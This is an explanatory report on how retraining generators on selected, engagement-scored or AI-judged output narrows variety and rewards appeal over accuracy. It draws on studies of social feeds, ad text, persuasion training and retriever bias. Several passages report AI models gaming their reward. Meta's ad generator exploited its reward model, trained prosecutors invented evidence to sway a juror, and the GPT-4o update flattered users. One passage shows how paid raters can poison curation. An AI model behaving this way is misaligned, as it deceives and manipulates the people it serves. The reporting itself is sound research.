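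When the audience's tastes are fixed, the generator ends up producing only the best-scoring item, however rare that item was at the start. If tastes drift and there is no reference data, it can end up producing only any one of the items with distinct features. For example, once a generator produces only sunsets, the audience's taste settles on sunsets, and nothing in the loop shifts the output or the taste away from them.

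The system's end state can depend on which kind of post has an early lead. Suppose provocative and calm posts have no features in common, and the audience's tastes always match the latest mix exactly. If 55% of posts are provocative, the audience slightly favors them, so selection raises their share, which strengthens the taste for them. If their share starts at 45%, the same process drives it down to zero. In the Pólya urn a lead only tends to persist, but here it grows until only one kind of post remains.

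Wei and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strong leader locks in. For items with no features in common, their proof applies only if the leader already makes up more than seven eighths of the output and the audience's taste is close to the leader. The proof therefore covers the final stage of a takeover better than the beginning.

The researchers started their experiments with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at about 10% of the images. They gave the simulated audience an initial preference for airplanes in one run and for cats in another. After 20 rounds without real photographs, airplanes made up more than 95% of the output in the first run, and cats dominated the second. When 90% of the images in each round were real photographs, the classes kept nearly equal shares in both runs.

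These runs provide little evidence about the effect of drift, because tastes moved only 1% of the way toward the output in each round. A fixed taste for airplanes or cats would have given nearly the same result. When the researchers let tastes move 30% of the way, airplanes took over more slowly, because the audience at first got used to the mixed output. The drift reinforced the takeover only after airplanes had become common. Wei and colleagues do not establish how often chance alone would determine which end state such a system reaches.

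They also prove that enough reference data produces a single end state whatever the starting mix and taste. The condition is

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where η is the share of generated data in each round. L_p and L_w are upper limits on how strongly the retraining step reacts to a change in the generator's output and in the audience's taste. Both grow very quickly as the audience becomes more selective. With the selectivity used in the image tests, the condition allows less than one generated item in ten billion. The runs with 10% generated data ended in the same place anyway, so the proof shows that a safe level exists but is useless for finding it.

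The choice of reference data can matter as much as the quantity. In one test, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output even though selection favored airplanes. When half of the data was real photographs drawn evenly from all ten classes, each of the four ended with between 5.9% and 7.7% of the output. They then cut real photographs to a third of the data but drew almost all of them from those four classes, and each class's share ended between 8.4% and 11.3%.

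The same general pattern appeared in text. The researchers retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write news items in four categories. When the initial preference was for sports and they used only generated text, sports made up more than 90% of the output by the tenth round. When the initial preference was for science and technology, that category took over instead. Reference data again limited the change.

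### Raters who pull in different directions

Some raters may want the opposite of what others want. Suppose a fraction q of them give provocative posts twice the weight of calm ones, and the rest give calm posts twice the weight of provocative ones. In the large-K limit without reference data, the outcome depends on q:

- If q is at least two thirds, provocative posts take over completely.
- If q is at most one third, calm posts take over.
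- In between, the provocative share settles at 3q − 1.

When each side gives its favorites twice the weight, a 60% majority ends up with 80% of the output, and a minority of less than a third ends up with nothing. When each side gives its favorites ten times the weight, the same 60% majority gets only 62%. Strong, clearly separate tastes can therefore preserve more variety than mild ones.

The opposing raters could be malicious. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, so that the rival trains its next generator on them. The effect depends on the covariance between the weights that genuine and malicious raters give to the same items. If it is positive, the malicious raters still tend to favor what genuine raters like, and the average weight that genuine raters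 give to the outputs keeps rising. If it is negative, that average can stall or fall.

Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated audience that ranked the image classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first. The attackers reversed the recorded preference in 20% of the comparisons. When they chose the comparisons with an algorithm designed to do the most damage, the generator ended up producing mainly the three least-liked classes. Reversing 20% at random did much less harm, though the results varied between runs. A few well-chosen votes can evidently have more effect than one would expect from the simple fractions above. However, Wei and Zhang assumed that the attackers had good data on what the rival's users liked.

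Real photographs were only a partial defense, because they pulled the output back toward the original mix of classes but not toward what the users preferred. Reference data preserves whatever balance it contains, and it doesn't show which votes were honest.

Opposing tastes can also be genuine. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that the output can settle into a stable mixture, without any reference data, when two sufficiently different tastes guide selection. As the tastes become more separated, each one's share of the output approaches its share of the selections.

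Most of this benefit disappears when one taste has much more influence than another. In the researchers' CIFAR-10 tests, two tastes with equal influence preserved as much variety as three equally common classes. A 60–40 split preserved the equivalent of 2.2 classes, and a 70–30 split just over one, hardly better than a single taste. Five tastes with equal influence preserved the equivalent of 5.4. When the researchers retrained GPT-2 on texts chosen for two different target lengths, its output stayed more varied when the targets were further apart.

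Disagreement among raters preserves variety only if a minority consistently chooses something specific. When Zhao and colleagues let raters differ randomly around a shared score, without reference data, the process still ended on the items with the highest average weight.

In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) model two generators that train on each other's output. If people select one generator's output more carefully, they also change the other's training data, and the effects can return to the first generator in a later round. More selection by users brings a single generator's output closer to their preferences, but with two generators it can push the output further away. Zhang and colleagues prove that the pair still stabilizes if both use enough real data.

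### Losing variety without any selection

A generator can also lose variety without any scoring. If a developer trains each new model on a sample of the previous model's output, small errors accumulate and the output drifts away from the original data. Researchers call this model collapse. Rare items, the "tails" of the distribution, are especially likely to disappear.

Sampling alone can make a topic disappear. Suppose each round trains on 2,500 posts, and one post in 2,500 is about beekeeping. The next sample has a 37% chance of containing no beekeeping posts, and a model that exactly reproduces its training data would then never write about beekeeping again. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), earlier studies found that the error grows without limit if each round uses the same number of generated samples.

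Imperfect fitting makes the damage worse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) separates four sources of error in diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. One source is limited data combined with a model that can't represent every pattern. Another, truncation, can cause progressive drift by itself. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tracks how such errors build up when each training round mixes new real data with generated data.

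In the worked example, if provocative and calm posts have equal weights, random sampling moves the provocative share up or down with no consistent direction. In the very long run one kind disappears, and provocative posts have a 10% chance of being the kind that remains, equal to their original share. If their weight is doubled, they are almost certain to replace calm posts, provided the samples are reasonably large. Selection also changes the share of common items much faster than random sampling does. Over ten rounds of 2,500 posts, random sampling would usually change the 10% share by only a couple of percentage points, while selection with large K raises it to 99%.

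Larger samples and more accurate training reduce model collapse, but they don't stop selection from eliminating variety, which happens in the selection formula even with unlimited samples and perfect training. Reference data helps with both problems. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes two ways earlier research has used it. One keeps the original data and all later generated data in the training set, and the other adds real data while limiting the generated share. Real data pulls the generator back toward the original mix when there is no selection, but with selection the generator settles on a different mix, as with the 25% in the example.

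The two processes can occur together. Developers often filter generated data by comparing it with real data, which should remove errors. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that this filtering speeds up the loss of variety when the real data is small and one-sided. For example, a hospital that checks synthetic patient records against its own patients may throw out records of conditions that are rare there but common elsewhere. In their experiments, a shared reference built by several organizations reduced this loss.

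### A fixed menu and perfect retraining

The formula can only change the shares of items that the generator already produces, so an item with zero probability stays at zero however good it would be. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, but the best item may still never appear. By the formula, a post that starts at one in a million and has twice the weight of every other post would need 20 rounds to reach half the output. But in a real round of 50,000 candidates, there is only about a 5% chance that it appears even once.

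In practice, retraining can also add items that were not in the starting set. A generator trained on provocative posts may learn the general pattern and write posts more provocative than any in its training data. Scores could then rise above the original maximum, and the output would not settle on the highest-scoring starting item. People also expand the set when they write new prompts or bring in news.

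Retraining is also less exact than the formula assumes. In Wei and colleagues' image tests, each airplane image had nearly 150 times the weight of any other image, so the large-K formula predicts that the airplanes' share would rise from 10% to about 94% in one round. With a diffusion model, it reached only 58% to 59% after ten rounds, in three runs. One likely reason is that each round kept half of the candidates, which leaves little room to be selective if each image can be kept only once. The images also became blurry, which made the classifier less certain what they showed.

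GPT-2's results departed further from the theory. Even when Wei and colleagues trained it only on real news with equal amounts of each category, it generated some categories more than others, and their shares fluctuated between rounds. The direction of change still matched the predictions in both the image and the text experiments. The formula therefore predicts which content will become more common better than it predicts how many rounds that will take. For generators trained on real clicks, the score itself is also much harder to determine.

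## What selection for engagement favours

In the last section's worked example, provocative posts spread because they had twice the weight of calm ones. On a real platform, the weights come from what people click, watch and reply to, which can differ from what they say they want to see.

Researchers distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behavior, from stated preferences, which people report themselves. Someone who reads forty angry replies under a post has revealed an interest in them. The same person can state a preference by answering a survey question about the post or pressing a "show less" button. Economists have traditionally trusted behavior more, because people's answers may not predict what they do. Critics of engagement ranking reply that a quick reaction is a poor record of what someone values on reflection. Platforms mostly use behavior, since they record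 far more clicks than survey answers.

### Two timelines for the same users

Early evidence that hostility attracts engagement was correlational. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found this correlation on Facebook and Twitter in the years before the 2020 US election. The data could not separate the effect of the ranking algorithm from the effect of users' choice to follow angry accounts.

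*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two timelines for each user. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts Twitter's ranking algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these posts in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own, whether the post attacked the other side if it was political, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

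The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations. A value of 0.47 means that the average was higher in the ranked timeline by nearly half the typical spread in the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political posts | +0.75 |
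| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers want posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Readers want posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the ranked posts slightly better. Their behavior and stated wishes differed on politics, where the ranker chose angrier posts and users wanted them less. The ranked timeline made readers feel both angrier and happier. The researchers had predicted that it would make them happier and less angry, on the theory that a platform keeps whatever brings people back. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

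The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more often Democrats. They also had to consider every post, while ordinary users scroll past many. A larger limitation is that the study captured a single moment. If users had already learned to write posts that the ranker favours, the chronological timeline contained such posts too, and the comparison understates the ranker's long-run effect. However, Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on their general hostility toward the other party.

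### Likes and replies

The size of the gap seems to depend on which responses a platform counts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024. A language model labeled the posts in their feeds with 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and preserving nature. The researchers then scored, from −1 to 1, how closely the values in different sets of posts matched the ones each user professed.

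X's ranker favored posts that matched people's values less well than posts from the accounts they followed generally did. Posts from those accounts matched people's values moderately well, scoring 0.30, while the ones the ranker was more likely to promote scored −0.15.

Users' likes and reposts correlated with their values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies barely did, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People apparently like what they agree with and often reply to what they want to dispute. X's ranking formula gives replies much more weight than likes, up to 27 times as much in the 2023 code. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which users argue with a post, the ranker shows them more like it, and they argue again.

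They have not tested that explanation directly. The data on individual responses came from only 149 participants, and replies made up just 6.8% of the responses. The mismatch was also clearer for Democrats than for Republicans. In a second study, the correlation between professed and promoted values was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

### An advertising model trained on clicks

Both audits concern posts that already existed. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train a model that writes ad text. Advertisers on Facebook can enter a text and have a language model suggest variations. They choose which ones to run, up to five texts per advertisement. The first version, from November 2023, used a model that imitated examples of good rewriting. Meta trained its successor, AdLlama,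 using click rates.

The training relied on an older practice. Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts for one advertisement while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same, so a difference in clicks between two such texts could not come from the picture. The team proceeded in three steps:

1. They built about 7 million pairs of texts from these tests and marked the one with the higher click rate as the winner. Each text had appeared at least 2,000 times.
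2. They trained a reward model, a model that gives each text a score r, to predict the winners. The predicted chance that text 1 beats text 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so equal scores give 50% and a lead of one point gives 73%.
3. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the generator toward texts with high scores.

For the third step, the team used the preference-training formula from the last section and subtracted a penalty for length, because the model tended to write longer and longer advertisements.

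The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of its errors were unavoidable because click counts vary by chance. An advertisement with a true click rate of 3% gets about 60 clicks from 2,000 showings, give or take eight, so chance decides many comparisons between texts with similar click rates. Even a weak signal can change what a generator writes, because training applies it to many texts and always pushes in the same direction.

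Too much training for higher scores can also make a generator's output worse. As training went on, the scores kept rising, but the advertisements eventually became repetitive or irrelevant because the generator had started to exploit mistakes in the reward model. This problem is called over-optimization or reward hacking. The team chose an earlier version of the generator instead, using a small number of human judgments and a second reward model trained on different data.

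Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 American advertisers between 16 February and 25 April 2024. About half of them got AdLlama and the rest got a model that imitated curated examples. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% range from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8), but they did not create more advertisements.

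The increase in variations matters for the loop because clicks on these texts could train the next version of the generator. Advertisers act as a first group of raters, since a text reaches Facebook's users only if an advertiser selects it. A generator that pleases both advertisers and users therefore supplies more potential training data.

The trial covered only one turn of the feedback loop. AdLlama learned from human-written advertisements in what the team describes as a single round of training on past data, with repeated rounds as a possible next step. Jiang and colleagues call the click rate a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. The trial compared clicks, views and use of the tool, so it could not show whether the better-performing advertisements described their products more or less accurately.

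### Advertising systems since AdLlama

Later published systems have mostly changed what the score measures or where it is used, and they provide little evidence about a generator that is repeatedly retrained on the clicks its own output receives.

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's next system, which leaves the generator unchanged. A language model writes several versions of a promotional text, and a scoring model trained on past experiments ranks them. The language model uses the ranking to write improved versions, and a live test then sends more traffic to those that do well. The main test compared 40 AI versions of an email with 10 human ones on 5.1 million recipients. The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human version, and AI versions took the first six places.

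Part of that success came from having more attempts. If the AI and human emails had been equally good, the 40 AI versions among the 50 would still have filled all of the top six places about one time in four. Only 22 of the 40 AI versions beat the human average, so the typical AI email had no clear advantage. The benefit came from producing many candidates and letting readers find the few very good ones.

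The scoring model could not have identified the best emails by itself. The email it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, and it ranked the winning email 19th. Repeated rounds of improvement against the same scoring model were also counterproductive. In a separate offline test, one round raised the average score by 0.36 points, as measured by an independent scoring model. After three rounds, the gain over the original texts was only 0.16 by that measure, although it was 0.28 according to the model guiding the process. Lee and colleagues therefore used a single round. They measured engagement, not purchases.

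Two other systems add more measures to the reward. *Interactor* (2026) trains a writer of search advertisements on predicted clicks, but also uses AI judges to check how informative a text is and whether it matches the page it links to. *RELATE* (2026) rewards quality, variety and conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants. After deployment, the share of showings that led to both a click and a conversion was 9.19% higher than with the previous system. An empty promise is less likely to produce a conversion than a click, though a false claim about a product can produce both.

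### Does training on approval make a model less honest?

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, examined both the content and the response to it. The title refers to an essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about eight billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, and were told to stay faithful to the source.

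For each source, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini from short character descriptions, each picked the version that would win their money, vote or like. The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the version the majority picked. This is close to one round of the selection process in the previous section, with two candidates. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the simulated people's comments on both versions.

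El and Zou then had GPT-4o check what the models wrote for 1,024 new sources per task. The table gives the percentage of texts it flagged. The last column compares text feedback with the untrained model.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | +40% |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | +14% |
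| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | +12% |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 | +8% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | +27% |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | +26% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | +16% |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 | +40% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | +189% |
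| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | −29% |

Most of the figures rose, but several of the large percentages are based on only a handful of texts. Qwen's 40% increase in misrepresentation means about 13 flagged pitches out of 1,024 instead of 9. El and Zou ran the same check on the trained model three times, and the check flagged between 10 and 15 pitches each time.

The biggest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After training with text feedback, they beat the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time, and the share flagged for disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of the time, but disinformation fell. Qwen's sales pitches won at most 50.5% of the time after training, although the checker flagged them for misrepresentation more often.

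The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, which makes the trade-off look more regular than it is. In the detailed results, the gain in votes is for Llama and the rise in disinformation is for Qwen.

The labels also cover less than their names suggest. The disinformation check flagged any number that was missing from the source. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80. That was an error, but the check would also flag a correct figure taken from elsewhere. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back", so it measured style rather than accuracy. The misrepresentation check came closer to measuring consumer harm. For example, it flagged a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

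### Who is in the audience

Some of the simulated people in *Moloch's Bargain* were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation again rose, by an average of 19% and 18%, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. The effects of selection therefore depended partly on how the researchers described the audience.

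Unlike either audience, real buyers can look up a claim, ask a friend or return a disappointing product, so a false claim probably helps less in a market where they have time to react. Such a claim may help just as much on a social network, where people like a post and scroll on.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products, and the participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. That is close to the result with the simulated audience. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, though the same 38 people made them about the same 49 products, so the uncertainty is larger than reported. The participants saw only the descriptions. Their choices confirm that training made the pitches more attractive, but they do not show whether the winning pitches were misleading.

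### Fabricated evidence in a simulated trial

The closest follow-up so far, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), applied much stronger pressure and found a much larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues trained language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historical criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge could check every claim against the record. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade another language model, acting as a juror, and its reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's estimate of its own likelihood of convicting changed.

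Qwen3-8B raised a juror's estimate from a starting point of 10% by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 after 100 training steps. The number of claims it invented rose from about one per case to more than six. Models trained only on the trials also invented more claims when they later acted as a house seller or a nutritionist. By the end of training, the smaller Qwen3-4B used false information in 73% of cases when trained against a neutral juror and in nearly all cases when trained against a stubborn, more skeptical one.

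To find out which tactics were associated with success, the researchers then sorted the arguments in 8,800 simulated trials into 42 types and adjusted for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most strongly associated with changing the juror's mind. Logical argument was also associated with success. Honest persuasion could therefore earn a reward, but so could fabrication, which was apparently easier to learn.

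Some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate. After training, the models were worse at recognizing their own false claims, even when asked outside the trial. But when the team also trained them to spot fabrications, they became almost perfect at it and still used misleading tactics about as often as before. Penalizing those tactics directly cut them by more than half but made the models considerably less persuasive.

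This evidence shares a weakness with *Moloch's Bargain* because the juror was a language model. The same model also counted the fabrications. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the stronger training caused the larger effect. Still, the two results together fit the theory that one round of choosing between two versions changes a generator far less than prolonged optimization does.

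### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Users' ratings helped to shape an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

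OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for correctness, safety, helpfulness and other qualities. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually points to a real fault. But it can also favor agreeable answers, since people tend to approve of responses that take their side. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

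OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response. The user trial relied on much the same kind of evidence as the training, so if users approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in the trial.

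The evidence that the ratings caused the problem is good but incomplete. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company thought the changes might have caused the problem in combination, even though each had looked harmless separately. It did not publish a comparison with and without the new reward. Unlike the simulations, the episode involved a real product and real users, whose short-term approval was misleading.

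The incident also shows how people can interrupt a loop. OpenAI's staff read the model's answers and users' comments over the weekend, judged the behavior unacceptable despite the good test results, and restored the older version. A system that retrained itself automatically on the ratings would have had no signal to do so.

### When engagement and quality part ways

Very different changes in content can produce the same rise in engagement, so a rise alone cannot show that content has become worse. Suppose that 20 of 100 sales pitches exaggerate, 20 others are unusually clear, and the rest are ordinary. If the exaggerated pitches have a click rate of 4% and all others 3%, a generator trained on pitches in proportion to their clicks will exaggerate 25% of the time, up from 20%. If the clear pitches have the 4% rate instead, exaggeration falls to just under 19%. The average click rate rises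 from 3.2% to 3.25% in both cases.

The traits that earn clicks seem most likely to be ones readers want when readers can judge the content before they respond. In the Music Lab experiment, people could listen to a song before they decided to download it, and the best songs rarely did badly. But people click on an advertisement before they have used the product, and thank a chatbot for its advice before they have followed it. In such cases, the clicks and thanks measure how good the content looks, which a generator can improve without improving anything else.

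The type of response also matters. Likes and reposts on X were mostly in line with people's values while replies mostly were not, so a platform could increase engagement in line with those values or against them, depending on how it weights each type of response. Subject matters too, as Milli and colleagues found with politics. They also cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts, so hostility may attract engagement without being necessary for it.

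A signal that tracks quality at first can stop doing so under heavy optimization. Meta's advertising model gained real clicks from moderate training, but further training produced repetitive text that scored well only on the reward model. The reward model's predictions no longer matched what people would click, a mismatch that new human responses can reveal. In the GPT-4o update, however, ChatGPT's testers did approve of the flattering answers, so collecting more of the same approval would not have corrected the problem.

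Later outcomes can help separate quality from appeal. A returned product or a canceled subscription is evidence against the pitch that sold it. But these outcomes are hard to train on because they are rare and arrive weeks after the click. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases were too sparse, and returns are even rarer than purchases.

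## Why automated raters often prefer machine-written text

Automated raters can score content before anyone has responded to it. Search engines and chatbots that look up documents use a neural retriever, a model that scores how well a passage fits a query. Developers can use an AI judge to compare drafts or product descriptions. Both kinds of rater often score machine-written text above human text that says the same thing, a tendency called source bias. In a feedback loop, this bias gives machine-written text an advantage before any person has seen it.

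### How a retriever scores a passage

A neural retriever turns the query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for every passage. It scores each passage by multiplying the numbers in the same positions of the two lists and adding up the results. If a query has the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and a passage has (0.8, 0.3), the score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. A passage with (0.5, 0.9) scores 0.54 and ranks lower. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. A passage can score well without sharing any words with the query. Older word-matching methods, such as BM25, count shared words and give rare ones more weight. Some search systems also pass the best results to a re-ranker, a second model that reorders them.

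Most retrievers learn from queries paired with passages that people have labeled relevant. Training raises the scores of those passages and lowers the scores of others. Any feature that separates the two groups can affect the score, even a feature of style unrelated to the query.

A retriever replaces the human rater when its scores determine which pages get exposure, or which pages a language model is given before it writes, and this requires no clicks from readers.

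### How an AI judge compares two texts

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, describe a common way to have a language model rate text. The researcher shows the model two summaries of an article, asks which is better, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. The researcher then swaps the order of the summaries and asks again. Each summary's score is the average of its two results, so a summary that gets 80% when shown first and 50% when shown second scores 65%.

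Swapping the order of the two texts matters because order affects which one a judge picks. In these tests, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. A judge that always picks the first text will pick each text 50% of the time when the two orders are averaged, which can hide a real preference.

A developer who keeps the winning text and retrains the generator on it has replaced the human rater with the judge.

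### The original measurement of source bias

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) named source bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, which was published at a conference in 2024. They used Llama 2 to rewrite every item in two collections of human text: 5,183 scientific abstracts (SciFact) and 109,739 Wikipedia passages (NQ320K). They did not give the model the search queries, so it could not tailor its versions to them. They then searched a single pool containing both the original and rewritten texts.

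The table shows how often a relevant human-written or machine-written passage ranked first for the 300 SciFact queries. The relative difference is the human figure minus the machine figure, divided by the average of the two, so a negative value means machine text ranked first more often.

| System | Type | Human version first | Machine version first | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 26.7% | 21.0% | +24% |
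| Contriever | Neural retriever | 24.0% | 31.0% | −26% |
| TAS-B | Neural retriever | 20.0% | 31.7% | −45% |
| ANCE | Neural retriever | 15.3% | 24.7% | −47% |
| monoT5 | Neural re-ranker | 19.7% | 39.7% | −67% |

The relative difference makes the effect look larger than the share of first places does. When ANCE ranked a relevant passage first, that passage was the machine version 62% of the time. Across the four neural retrievers and both collections, the share ranged from 52% to 63%. The gap is also smaller when the measure covers more of the list. For ANCE on SciFact, the relative difference shrinks from −47% for first place to −14% for the top five places.

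Dai and colleagues checked whether the rewrites were simply better by having people compare 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. The majority found the two versions equally relevant in 98% to 100% of pairs and equally well written in 86% to 90%. The sample was small, and the annotators were the researchers and their colleagues. However, the retrievers also performed about equally well when searching the human and machine collections separately.

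### Is predictable text the reason?

Dai and colleagues noticed that the machine versions had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A model that gives every word in a text a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their writing is usually easy for other language models to predict. Many retrievers were built from language models and may have kept a bias toward such text.

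In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents with different amounts of randomness in its word choice. Less randomness gave lower perplexity, meaning the text was more predictable to a language model, and higher scores from ANCE, a retrieval model. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in all three datasets. They argue mathematically that learning to predict words and learning to retrieve passages push a model's parameters in partly the same direction.

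The researchers also estimated the causal effect of perplexity for six retrievers on three datasets. Lower perplexity significantly raised the score in 10 of the 18 combinations, though they describe the effect as relatively weak. Their method assumes that machine authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If machine text also differs in vocabulary or structure, the method wrongly attributes the effects of those differences to perplexity.

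Averages can correlate strongly even when perplexity poorly predicts the scores of individual passages. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared the human and machine versions of each passage directly. If predictability raised retrieval scores, the version with lower perplexity should have scored higher in well over half of the pairs. The rate was close to 50%, and for Contriever on SciFact it was only 42%. They measured perplexity by attaching a word-predicting component to the retriever, which may be imprecise because retrieval training had changed the model that the component was built for. Still, perplexity alone seems inadequate to explain the preference.

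### What relevance training teaches

Xion and Nejdl also pointed out that the retrievers in the original experiment had all trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages labeled for relevance. They therefore tested Contriever before and after different kinds of training. The results for NQ320K were:

| Training on labeled queries | Human version first | Machine version first | Machine share |
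|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% | 56% |
| NQ320K, human-written | 41.7% | 14.6% | 26% |
| NQ320K, rewritten by Llama 2 | 22.1% | 36.7% | 62% |

The retriever searched the same passages each time, so differences in their quality can't explain the reversals. All four retrievers in the experiment favored human text after training on the human-written NQ320K data, which may be partly because they were trained and tested on the same collection. Training on human text did not always have this effect. The human-written SciFact data gave mixed results, and retrievers trained on MS MARCO favored machine text even though its passages were written before chatbots were common.

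Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this preference in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. In MS MARCO, a dataset commonly used to train retrievers, passages labeled relevant are more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly more specific words. Machine rewriting changes human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns the style of a typical relevant passage will therefore score machine text higher for its style.

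In a test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets, the five trained mainly on relevance labels favored machine text on every dataset, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The other eight had mixed preferences. Making the machine passages longer than the human ones did not reverse the result.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed only the passages used as wrong answers in training. When they used passages labeled relevant to other queries, right and wrong answers had a similar style, and the average preference for machine text was 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.097 when they added wrong answers from the whole collection, and to 0.109 when they used only those. A value of 0.1 means machine text took about 55% of the top five places, with higher places counting more. The retrievers with the weakest preference were also less accurate.

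Relevance training does not always increase the preference for machine text. Contriever strongly favored machine text on one dataset of complex questions before training, at 0.273, and training on MS MARCO reduced this to 0.004. Training seems to move retrievers with very different starting points toward a similar, modest preference. Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor but not the only cause, since changing the wrong answers used in training also changes how difficult the training is.

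The predictability and training explanations are partly compatible, because predictability is one of the traits that labeled passages share. But the training explanation also accounts for the reversals, and it implies that retrievers may come to favor machine text more as it spreads into their training data.

### Do AI judges favor their own writing?

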